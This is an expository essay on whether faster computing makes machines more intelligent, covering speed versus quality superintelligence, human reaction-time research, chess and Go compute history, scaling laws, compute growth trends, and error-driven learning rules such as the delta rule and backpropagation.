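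*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports two more replies. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala suggests that a machine could think better than people by having more powerful mental representations, or ways of organizing what it knows. A chess master, for example, sees a few familiar patterns where a beginner sees thirty pieces. The other reply is that engineers might emulate a human brain, which means simulating it on a computer in enough detail that it thinks as the person did. Faster hardware would then speed up a mind that already had human insight, so the comparison with a dog would not apply.

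Both replies give good reason to doubt Walsh's wider conclusion that machine intelligence is unlikely to grow far beyond ours. Neither shows that speed alone can turn a lesser mind into a greater one, because the first adds better representations and the second starts with a human mind. Vinge had already allowed for this in an aside, writing that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" and then run at high speed might be different.

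### Speed and quality

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Speed superintelligence*. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes the second kind as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". To tell which advantage a machine has, we can ask whether an ordinary person could have done the same work with unlimited time and patience.

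Speed alone would still be a huge advantage. Everitt and his co-authors cite Bostrom's suggestion that an artificial mind might think up to a million times faster than a person. At that speed, it would do about 2,700 years of human thinking in one day.

Minds also differ in quality, as we can see by comparing species. Hutter writes that humans are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs", and that dogs are not just faster than worms, though nobody can say exactly what makes the difference.

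Probably the best reason to think that speed could produce quality is that a faster mind might improve its own methods. A person with 2,700 years to work could invent new notation and techniques, as mathematicians did with algebra and calculus, and then solve problems they couldn't have solved at the start. People can do this because they can notice that a method is poor and look for another, which we have little reason to think a dog can do.

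### Speeding up the thinker or the world

In the discussion so far, only the mind speeds up. Hutter points out that the result depends on whether the world around it speeds up too, and he works through the combinations.

An agent betting on a biased coin has to estimate from earlier tosses how often it lands heads. If the coin is not too far from fair, the typical error after *n* tosses is about 50/√*n* percentage points. The estimate is off by about 5 points after 100 tosses, and halving that error takes 400 tosses in total.

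If the agent and the coin both run twice as fast, the agent still sees the same number of tosses and can take the same number of thinking steps before each bet. It makes the same bets and wins the same amount, in half the time by an outside clock. Hutter extends this to a whole simulated world that speeds up evenly, and whose inhabitants would not notice the change. If they could see our world, we would seem slower to them but no less intelligent.

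If only the coin speeds up fourfold, there are 400 tosses between bets instead of 100. The agent's error falls from 5 points to 2.5, although it thinks no faster. To the agent, this is the same as being slowed down, which Hutter says does not necessarily make it dumber. He compares it to having slow colleagues. If they answered faster, your own work would improve. But the agent benefits only if it can keep up. If it has time to count only 100 tosses, the other 300 are wasted.

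If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each toss. It could check for patterns it previously had to ignore, such as whether heads tends to follow tails. Hutter expects this to lead to better decisions, because reflection is a key part of intelligence. He also suspects, less confidently, that there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. The coin game does have such a limit. If the tosses are independent, once the agent has counted the heads in 100 tosses, thinking longer won't make its estimate as good as one from 400 tosses.

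To a biologist whose mind ran a million times faster, a two-day wait for bacteria to grow would feel like about 5,500 years. A mathematician at that speed could keep working, because proofs rarely depend on new information from the outside world. Bostrom expects that world to seem very slow to a speed superintelligence, which might cope partly by living in a virtual one.

In Hutter's remaining case, two programs respond identically to every input, but one is faster. He asks whether the faster one is more intelligent and doesn't quite answer. But he notes that anyone who denies that faster hardware makes a machine more intelligent could also deny that faster software does.

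If two chess programs choose the same move in every position, but one takes a second and the other an hour, nobody can tell them apart when they play by post. In a game with a clock, the slower program runs out of time or has to move before it has finished computing, so the two play differently. Speed is therefore part of the ability only when the task has a deadline, as most tasks do.

Hutter also concludes that general intelligence may still be a long way off if most progress in AI has come from faster hardware, if speed is separate from intelligence, and if humans are truly intelligent. He calls this "a lot of ifs", and his next examples cast doubt on the second.

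### Answers that improve with time

Some procedures, such as long division, give the same answer however long they run, so a faster computer just finishes them earlier. Others, called anytime algorithms, produce a rough answer quickly and keep improving it until someone stops them.

A faster computer can make better decisions when time is limited. For example, a delivery van with 15 stops can visit them in about 1.3 trillion different orders. A simple route-planning program starts with any order, swaps two stops, keeps the change if the route gets shorter, and repeats. If the van leaves in ten seconds, a computer that tries more swaps in that time will usually find a shorter route. This is why Hutter finds it hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence.

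Extra speed can also stop helping the same program. It may reach a route that no single swap can shorten, although a completely different order would be better. It could then run for a year without improving. According to Hutter, some algorithms reach the best possible answer if they run long enough, mostly in well-defined search and planning problems. In messier situations, especially those that involve learning, many level off below the best answer.

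The exception in theory is AIXI, which scores highest on Legg and Hutter's formula. With infinite computing power, it would make the best possible decision in any situation. We therefore arguably know at least one general procedure that lacks only computing power. But because it needs an infinite amount, AIXI doesn't show that any speed-up we could build would be enough.

In the dispute about the dog, Walsh in effect assumes that a dog's way of learning levels off long before it could play chess, while Yampolskiy assumes that it might keep improving. Knowing how fast the dog thinks doesn't help us decide which of them is right.

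Once a program finds the best possible answer, running it faster can't improve that answer. Hutter imagines a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe. A program can find the best move by minimax search, which follows every possible continuation to the end and assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, so any modern computer finishes almost immediately, and one a million times faster would play no better.

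Chess also has a best strategy, and the same search would find it, but the search is far too long to complete. More speed therefore keeps helping, though by less than one might expect. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much work:

$$\text{extra moves ahead} = \frac{\log(\text{speed-up})}{\log 35}$$

A chess computer that checks every possible move sees about two moves further in the same time if it is a thousand times faster, and about four if it is a million times faster, counting each player's move separately. Real chess programs do better by skipping unpromising moves, but that gain comes from a better procedure rather than a faster computer. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Walsh adds that some problems can't be solved at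 any speed. For example, no program can work out, for every other program, whether that program will ever stop.

How much speed could help in real life depends partly on whether life is more like chess or like tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly. Hutter believes there is plenty of room above human intelligence because the real world is much richer than a board game, but he admits he can't rule out that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals.

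### Quick people and intelligent people

Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether people who think faster are more intelligent. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, pooled 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found a modest link between speed and intelligence. *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability* gives the average correlation in that review as −0.24, which is negative because people with higher test scores tend to take less time to respond. Squaring the correlation shows that speed accounts for about 6% of the variance in scores.

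The link is stronger when the speed task involves a choice. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* reports that the correlations in the same review ranged from −0.22 when people responded to a single signal to −0.4 when they chose among eight responses.

*How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023) tested whether Yampolskiy's point about timed tests could explain some of this. In the study, 200 people took a reasoning test with a time limit. They also pressed a key as fast as they could when a plus sign appeared in a box, with one, two or four boxes to watch. Reaction time and reasoning had a correlation of −0.42. Statistically removing the effect of the time limit weakened it only to −0.32, so timing explains some of the link but not most of it.

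They then separated basic speed, which affected all three versions of the task equally, from the extra time people needed as the number of boxes rose. Basic speed is the part that most resembles a computer's clock rate. After they accounted for the time limit, it had almost no relationship with reasoning (−0.07), while the extra time for harder choices had a fairly strong one (−0.48).

Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (*The diffusion model’s drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, 2026) reached a similar result with a different method and much larger samples, one of young adults and one of children aged nine and ten. Participants decided whether a picture matched one they had seen earlier. In the researchers' model, evidence for the right answer and evidence for the wrong answer build up separately, and the first to reach a threshold determines the response.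 Speed is the average of the two rates at which evidence builds up, and efficiency is the gap between them. If the rates go from 3 and 1 to 5 and 3, the person has become faster but no more efficient.

Efficiency explained between about 5% and 20% of the differences in general cognitive ability, and speed explained less than 1%. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake* had seemingly reached the opposite conclusion about skills such as updating information held in memory. But it relied on a measure of how quickly evidence moves a person toward the correct answer, and Weigard and colleagues show that this measure mostly tracks efficiency, so the disagreement is largely about what to call speed.

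More intelligent people are sometimes slower. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) studied 1,176 people who took an untimed test of 24 pattern puzzles, arranged from easy to hard. People with higher intelligence scores reached correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles but took longer on the remaining sixteen. We would expect roughly this if they had a better procedure for using extra time, and so had more reason to keep thinking.

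All of this evidence compares different people, and the closest thing to speeding up a single mind is an experiment with nicotine. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) gave participants nicotine through the skin in a double-blind trial. It shortened their reaction times and the delay before a brain signal associated with processing a stimulus, but had no effect on their intelligence test scores. A drug can speed people up only slightly, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it is evidence against the idea that speed itself causes faster people's higher scores.

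Schubert and colleagues suggest instead that the structure of the brain affects both speed and intelligence. Similarly, the genetic studies in Sheppard and Vernon's review attribute much of the correlation to genes that influence both. Among schoolchildren, shoe size is correlated with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but giving a child bigger shoes doesn't improve their reading. If speed in people is mostly a by-product of a well-organized brain, then a faster chip wouldn't make a program more intelligent, because replacing the chip doesn't change how the program is organized.

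The human results also cover a very small range of speeds. In Borter and colleagues' simplest task, the slowest participant took about twice as long as the fastest, whereas computers can differ by factors of thousands or more. So the studies can't show whether a million-fold speed-up would achieve little or produce a genius.

### When speed adds ability

An engineer can test whether a chip ten times faster would improve a particular program's answers by letting the program run ten times longer on the old computer. This is more direct than any comparison with people or dogs. If the answers don't get better, the faster chip won't improve them either. If they do, the faster chip will produce the same improvement in the original time, as long as the program isn't waiting for anything from outside.

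The test doesn't cover systems that developers could train only on the faster chip, since training can change the procedure itself. For a fixed program, speed adds ability only when the procedure can use more steps and the information it needs is already available.

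## What more computing power has bought

Chess let programmers measure how much ability extra speed adds, because a chess program can nearly always use more computing steps, and its games against rated players give a numerical measure of its strength. In 1997 a very fast machine beat the best player in the world, though speed may not have been the only reason.

### What speed did for chess

The possible continuations of a chess game form a tree, in which each legal move is a branch and each reply to it is a smaller branch. Minimax search can't follow every branch to the end, so a chess program stops after a certain number of half-moves (single turns by one player). It scores the resulting positions using rules about factors such as lost pieces and the king's safety, then works backwards to choose a move. If the search stops just before the opponent takes the program's queen, the score can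 make a disastrous move look fine, and searching one half-move further would reveal the problem.

Programs don't have to check all of the roughly 35 legal moves in each position, thanks to a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then looks at another move, and the first reply it considers wins a rook for the opponent. One good reply is enough to reject the move, so the program skips the others. If it happens to consider the best moves first, each extra half-move multiplies the work by only about 6, the square root of 35, and the program still picks the same move. So

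$$\text{extra half-moves} = \frac{\log(\text{speed-up})}{\log 6}$$

Doubling a computer's speed lets it search about 0.39 of a half-move further ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can search about 3.9 half-moves further, or roughly two more turns for each player.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, had 480 chess chips and evaluated about 200 million positions per second. Deep Thought, an earlier machine by some of the same engineers, evaluated about 700,000 positions per second when it beat a grandmaster in 1988. Deep Blue was nearly 300 times as fast, which by the formula would let it search about three half-moves deeper.

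IBM's company history attributes Deep Blue's win to "brute force computing power". The machine's engineers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), credit the chips and the parallel design, but also search extensions (which look deeper in selected lines of play), a complex scoring function, and a database of grandmaster games. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) called chip speed important but secondary. The team cared more about fitting onto one chip all the advice it could find in chess books, along with rules to cover the known weaknesses of computer players.

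Little of this was useful outside chess. NASA's Pathfinder mission to Mars used the same general-purpose IBM computer technology as Deep Blue, but Deep Blue's chess chips could only play chess. The method didn't even carry over to Go, another board game with simple rules. After each player has moved once, there are 400 possible positions in chess and just under 130,000 in Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go.

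In 2016, nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history. AlphaGo used very roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. But in Go, even with ideal pruning, searching one half-move further multiplies the work by about 19, so a Deep Blue that was 7,500 times faster would have searched only three half-moves further. AlphaGo also needed better methods. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising moves by sampling possible continuations, and neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

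### Steady gains from exponential growth

The history of Deep Blue and Go comes partly from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), in which Thompson, Ge and Manso measured the contribution of computing power in five fields. For each field, they collected records of programs' performance and the computing power used, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope gives the performance gain associated with each tenfold increase in computing power.

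| Field | Gain with ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

Elo is the rating system for chess players. A player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% against them.

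In all five fields, steady gains needed exponential growth in computing power. In chess, each gain of 242 Elo points took ten times as much computing power, because a program searches a tree of possible moves and ten times the speed always extends the search by about 1.3 half-moves. In weather forecasting, the computer divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much work. Three-day temperature forecasts from NOAA, the US weather agency, had an average error of 3 degrees Fahrenheit in 2017. If the trend holds, reducing that to 2 degrees will require a thousand times the computing power, or about 17 years of growth at NOAA's recent rate.

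"Explained" is used here in its statistical sense, which doesn't establish cause. Programs and computers improved over the same decades, so fitting a line to computing power alone also counts gains from better software as gains from computing power. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their shares include the changes to algorithms needed to use the extra power. Their better evidence that computing power causes the gains comes from engineers. NOAA can test whether a machine twice as fast would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours and seeing whether the forecast improves.

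Some of the numbers are also based on little data. The researchers went through about 200 papers on protein folding but could work out the computing power for only five systems. For oil, they relied on a single company because the records of the other three were too short or looked unreliable.

Still, the pattern is fairly convincing, and it shows that more computing power can be very valuable without widening the range of tasks a program can do. NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. Its forecasts got much better, but its programs still forecast only the weather.

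### Faster computers or better programs

One way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to run a new program on an old computer. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 100-megahertz PC from 1994. Deep Blue reached that level in 1997 with 480 special chips. Hsu had thought that a faster chess chip might bring champion-level play to desktop computers, but a better program could have done so without new hardware.

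This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that hardware accounts for nearly all the progress in chess, which is one way to read the 88% figure. Hardware mattered too, though. Old programs also play much better on new computers, and developers find improvements to modern programs by testing them in huge numbers of games, which they couldn't have done on the computers of 1994.

For language models, researchers usually measure an improved method by how much it reduces the compute needed. If a new method reaches the same accuracy with a tenth of the compute, they call it a tenfold gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper about comparing models across different tests, is unusual in also estimating how much more capable models become with a fixed amount of compute. This second measure has more to do with general intelligence, because a method that reaches an old result with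 less compute doesn't necessarily make a new one possible.

According to a widely cited estimate, better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, while compute itself grew about ten-million-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of that reduction. They took a small modern network, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Together, the ones they tested came to less than a factor of ten, and they estimate that others in the literature add less than another factor of ten, which leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained.

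Much of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help more at larger scale. Before 2017, many language programs used a design called an LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced it, lets each piece of text draw directly on all the earlier ones. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach higher accuracy. Extrapolating to the larger amounts of compute used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

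If this is right, progress can't be cleanly divided between faster computers and better ideas, because each adds to the effect of the other. The Transformer, for example, helps much more with a lot of computing power than with a little. However, the largest network in these experiments had only 29 million adjustable settings, which is tiny by commercial standards, so the conclusions about big models depend on trends continuing far beyond the range tested.

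### Scaling laws

The trends in question are scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how accurate a language model will be from the resources that go into training it. A simple version is

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + a\,C^{-b}$$

C is the training compute. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to already trained models.

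To calculate the loss, developers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, flip the sign, and average the results. A loss of 2.9 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 18 equally likely options. The loss can never reach zero because some text is unpredictable, such as the name that follows "my neighbour's dog is called".

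Suppose the floor is 1.9, the value Gundlach and colleagues used, and a model starts with a loss of 2.9. Suppose also that b is 0.15, which I picked only for illustration.

Ten times the compute then lowers the loss to 2.61, a hundred times to 2.40, and a thousand times to 2.25. Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining gap to the floor, so each gain is smaller than the last.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than they use today. In the example, that increase would close about 70% of the gap.

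It is harder to say how much ability this adds, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one piece of text in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1% to nearly 100%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its loss has fallen by only about 0.0005. A model that got slightly better at guessing common phrases could lower its loss by more than that. So two models with the same loss can have different abilities, and we can't tell from a smooth loss curve when a particular ability will appear.

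A lower loss does reflect some learning, because text covers almost every subject and a model can't predict all of it well without picking up some grammar, facts and arithmetic. Extra compute made NOAA's programs better at forecasting weather and language models better at many things, largely because of what each had to predict. But developers usually measure the loss on text similar to the training text, so a low loss is weak evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar situations, which the definitions of general intelligence emphasize.

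### Spending compute on the answer

Developers can also spend compute after training, by letting a model work longer on each question. The model can write out more intermediate steps before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it within 10 attempts and a 99% chance within 100. If it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts give it a 1% chance. These chances are calculated for independent attempts. Real attempts are less independent because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

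Somebody or something also has to recognize the right answer. A programmer can run tests on code, and a proof checker can verify a proof, but there is no such check for a business plan. Without one, the model can choose the most common answer among its attempts, which helps only if that answer is right. If a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, more attempts make it more likely to choose the wrong one.

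The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists using more compute to produce answers as a newer source of improvement, alongside training. It also describes a study in which AI systems completed well-specified software tasks that took human experts 30 minutes about 80% of the time. The length of tasks they could complete at that success rate was doubling about every seven months. This is real progress at sustained work, but the models' training also improved over the same period, so the trend doesn't show how much of the progress came from using more compute on answers.

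Spending is another clue. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reported in its *Data Insights* series that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. People who build these systems evidently find the extra compute worthwhile. However, they may be giving the agents more tasks rather than longer ones, and computers can partly check the software that agents write.

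### The Bitter Lesson and a reply

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He thinks researchers keep missing this because they plan as if the amount of compute were fixed. Building human knowledge into a program helps over a single project, but over a slightly longer period far more compute becomes available, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of methods that could use it.

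Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and image recognition. Deep Blue is only a partial example, because its engineers combined massive search with as much chess knowledge as they could fit on a chip. AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing itself, is a much better one.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later with a post called *A Better Lesson*, and returned to the argument in an essay on robot hands, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. There he grants that learning from large amounts of data "undeniably worked much better" than what came before, but objects that the process still depends on people. Scaling up takes huge amounts of energy and thousands of people to prepare the data, and engineers still decide what form the data takes when it reaches the network.

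Speech recognition is Brooks's most detailed case. A typical system learns from a microphone signal that has already been processed in ways engineers chose. The processing boosts the higher frequencies, which help to distinguish consonants, then cuts the sound into overlapping frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Many of these steps go back to telephone engineers, who had to work out how much of a voice they could remove before listeners stopped understanding it. For images, Brooks points to convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors all over a picture. A person chose that structure because moving an object within a picture doesn't change what the object is.

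Brooks is right that the successes contain human knowledge, but this weakens Sutton's argument less than it might seem, because the trend has mostly been toward building in less of that knowledge. Engineers improved speech recognition by removing explicit models of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and improved image recognition by removing rules about lines and shading, though they kept simpler assumptions about sound and space. Researchers later found that Transformers, which assume less about pictures than convolutional networks do, can match them if trained on enough images.

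Brooks has a better case where the data lacks information the task requires. Companies are training humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands, but video doesn't record what the fingers feel. More compute can extract more from a video, but it can't recover touch measurements that were never made. Sutton's lesson is about which methods work best as compute grows, and it doesn't imply that more compute is all that's needed.

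### Moravec's forecast

The roboticist Hans Moravec used hardware to predict when machines would match people. His estimate, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), starts with the retina, at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions, ten times a second each, or 10 million detections per second. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuits. Multiplying a billion by 75,000 and rounding up gives 100 trillion instructions per second for a whole brain.

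Home computers in 2008 were about 10,000 times too slow. Moravec expected them to catch up in 20 or 30 years, and predicted that robots would match the minds of increasingly intelligent animals along the way. Lizard-like robots would do chores such as dusting and taking out the garbage by 2010. Mouse-like robots would learn from rewards, monkey-like robots would rehearse actions mentally, and by 2040 robots with human intelligence would reason abstractly.

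The hardware arrived early. An Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI describes as the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 2,000 trillion simple operations per second. Each operation does less than one of Moravec's instructions, so the comparison is rough, but large data centres contain hundreds of thousands of these chips.

Robotics has not followed Moravec's schedule. No lizard-like household robot was doing a range of chores in 2010, and the abilities have arrived in nearly the reverse of the order he predicted. Computers now prove difficult theorems, which Moravec expected to come last, but Brooks can still list chores that any eight-year-old can do and humanoid robots can't reliably manage, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids, but his examples are easy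 to check.

Moravec proposed a test of his view that greater computer power would be enough. If he was right, robots should match animals and then people as processing rates rose. If he was wrong, some skills would "elude implementation in robots even after they have enough computer power". By his own numbers, computers are now powerful enough to apply this test, and dexterity looks like such a skill. That counts against the idea that processing power is sufficient, but it isn't necessarily evidence that brains use some principle that computers lack. The robots may just need better hands, sensors and training data.

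Moravec's estimate also covers only the computing power needed to run a mind, not the calculations needed to train it. Our World in Data estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 940 septillion calculations, the highest estimate for any model so far. If one calculation counts as one instruction, a computer running at the speed Moravec estimated for the human brain would need about 300,000 years to do them. The prediction for 2040 could still be right, but the hardware calculation gives us little reason to expect it.

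### How fast computing capacity is growing

According to Epoch AI's figures for late 2026, the supply of computing power is still growing exponentially. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of chips. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

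Only part of this growth comes from computers getting faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore rose by only about 26% a year, and most of the growth came from spending more money. The size of the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, reflects investors' expectations of AI more than advances in chip speed. It had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion, and needed as much power as 250,000 households.

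Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that a chip's performance at running models can improve much more than its raw speed suggests. The 4.6-fold figure is closer to a measure of useful work, but it still measures how much a given model can do in a day, and an agent that does more work while repeating the same mistakes has not become more capable.

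The main figures count hardware. To add up different chips, Epoch AI divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations each type can perform by the figure for an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips of that type. A chip counts the same whether it trains a new language model or recommends videos. Much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories, and Epoch AI names recommendation systems, image generation and biology among its likely uses.

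Epoch AI calls compute "an important input to AI capabilities", which seems right. The growth makes larger training runs and more experiments possible, so it matters to anyone forecasting AI. But it is weak evidence that general intelligence is near, because companies would also buy chips at this rate if they expected only many profitable narrow services.

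## How a system learns from its errors, and why it can stay narrow

Developers use much of this computing power to repeat one operation. A program produces an output, and their software measures how wrong it was, then changes the program's settings slightly so that the same input would give a better output. Nearly every well-known AI system of 2026 got most of its abilities this way. The same operation has also produced programs that play the video game Pong very well but do much worse when their opponent stops moving. A program can be this narrow even though it learns from its mistakes, as people do, and so can seem like a step toward a mind like ours.

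### Correcting an error without learning

A thermostat also responds to errors. If the target is 20 degrees and the room is at 17, it turns the heating on until the three-degree error is gone. But its rule, "heat when the room is below 20", never changes. If the radiator stays hot for ten minutes after it switches off, the room will overshoot to 21 degrees every evening.

Error-driven learning means using errors to change the rule a system follows. A thermostat that learned would use the overshoot to change its rule, perhaps by switching off at 19 degrees instead. A machine can keep correcting errors for years without changing its rule.

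### The delta rule

One of the simplest ways for a program to learn from errors is the delta rule, which the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960. Imagine a program that takes two numbers, multiplies each by a setting called a weight, and adds the results. After each attempt, it changes every weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - y)\,x_i$$

Here t is the target, y is the program's output, and x is the input that the weight multiplies. The learning rate η (eta) controls the size of the change. A weight changes more when its input is larger, because a larger input had more effect on the output, and it stays the same when its input is zero.

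Suppose the input is (1, 2), the target is 1, both weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first output is 0, so the error is 1. The rule adds 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 to the first weight and 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 to the second. With the new weights, the output is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5.

| Attempt | Weights | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
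| 3 | 0.15 and 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.175 and 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

Each update raises the output by 0.1 × (1² + 2²) = 0.5 times the remaining error, so the error halves each time and is below a thousandth after ten updates. A higher rate can make the error grow. At a rate of 0.5, the program would overshoot, and the error would go from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25.

The weights settle at 0.2 and 0.4, which give the right answer for (1, 2). The teacher might have meant "copy the first number" or "halve the second number", since both rules turn (1, 2) into 1. For the input (3, 1), the first rule gives 3 and the second gives 0.5. The program gives 1, which is wrong under either rule.

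More practice doesn't necessarily help. If the teacher adds (2, 4) with target 2, (3, 6) with target 3, and a million more examples in which the second number is double the first, the program gets them all right, so its weights don't change and its answer for (3, 1) is still wrong. A single example like (3, 1) would have helped more than the other million. Error-driven learning removes the errors that show up in training, so what a program learns depends heavily on how varied the training is.

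### From one layer to many

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron used a closely related rule. It gave yes-or-no answers and changed its weights only after a wrong one. In the 1958 demonstration that led the press to expect a conscious machine, a room-sized IBM computer simulating a perceptron took about 50 trials to learn to tell cards marked on the left from those marked on the right.

Mathematicians soon proved that the perceptron's rule will find weights that classify every training example correctly if such weights exist. For some simple tasks, no such weights exist. Suppose the perceptron should answer yes when exactly one of two lamps is on. It adds up the weights of the lit lamps and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. When both lamps are off, the total is zero and the answer should be no, so the threshold can't be negative. Either lamp alone should produce a yes, so each lamp's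 weight must be above the threshold. The sum of the two weights is then also above the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both lamps are on.

A second layer solves this. One unit in the middle can detect that at least one lamp is on, another can detect that both are, and the output can subtract the second from the first. The harder problem is training the middle units, since nobody tells them what they should have produced. The usual solution is backpropagation, which became popular in the 1980s. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards, giving each earlier unit a share that depends on how much it contributed:

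$$\delta_j = f'(z_j)\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k$$

To find unit j's share of the error, δ_j, the computer takes the error share of each unit k that j feeds into, multiplies it by the weight of the connection, and adds up the results. It then multiplies the sum by f′(z_j), which is how strongly j's output responds to a small change in its input. For example, if a unit feeds a single output through a weight of 0.5, that output was 0.4 too low, and f′(z_j) is 1, the unit's share is 0.2. The computer then updates the unit's incoming weights much as in the delta rule, with this share in place of the error. Developers train today's language models this way too.

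### Learning when the reward comes late

In a game, often nobody can say what the right move was. A player may lose on move 60 because of a mistake on move 12. In some Atari video games, thousands of steps can separate an action from its reward (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013).

One solution is to use later predictions to correct earlier ones. The program estimates the future reward from each position, makes a move, and compares its old estimate with what it now expects. The gap is the temporal-difference error:

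$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

V(s) is the estimate for the old position and V(s′) is the estimate for the new one. r is any reward received on the way, and γ (gamma) is a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less when it is below 1. Suppose a win is worth 1, γ is 1, and a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning at 60%. After the next roll, the estimate rises to 70%. The game isn't over, so r is 0 and the error is 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 61%.

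At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the estimate. Over many games, the effect of wins and losses spreads from the last few moves back to the opening.

### Sixty years of games

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, used an early version of this idea for checkers. His program scored each position with a weighted list of features, such as the number of pieces. It then calculated another score by looking several moves ahead, and changed the weights if the two scores differed. In 1959 he reported that such a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. But Samuel had supplied the features, so the program mostly learned how much weight to give each one.

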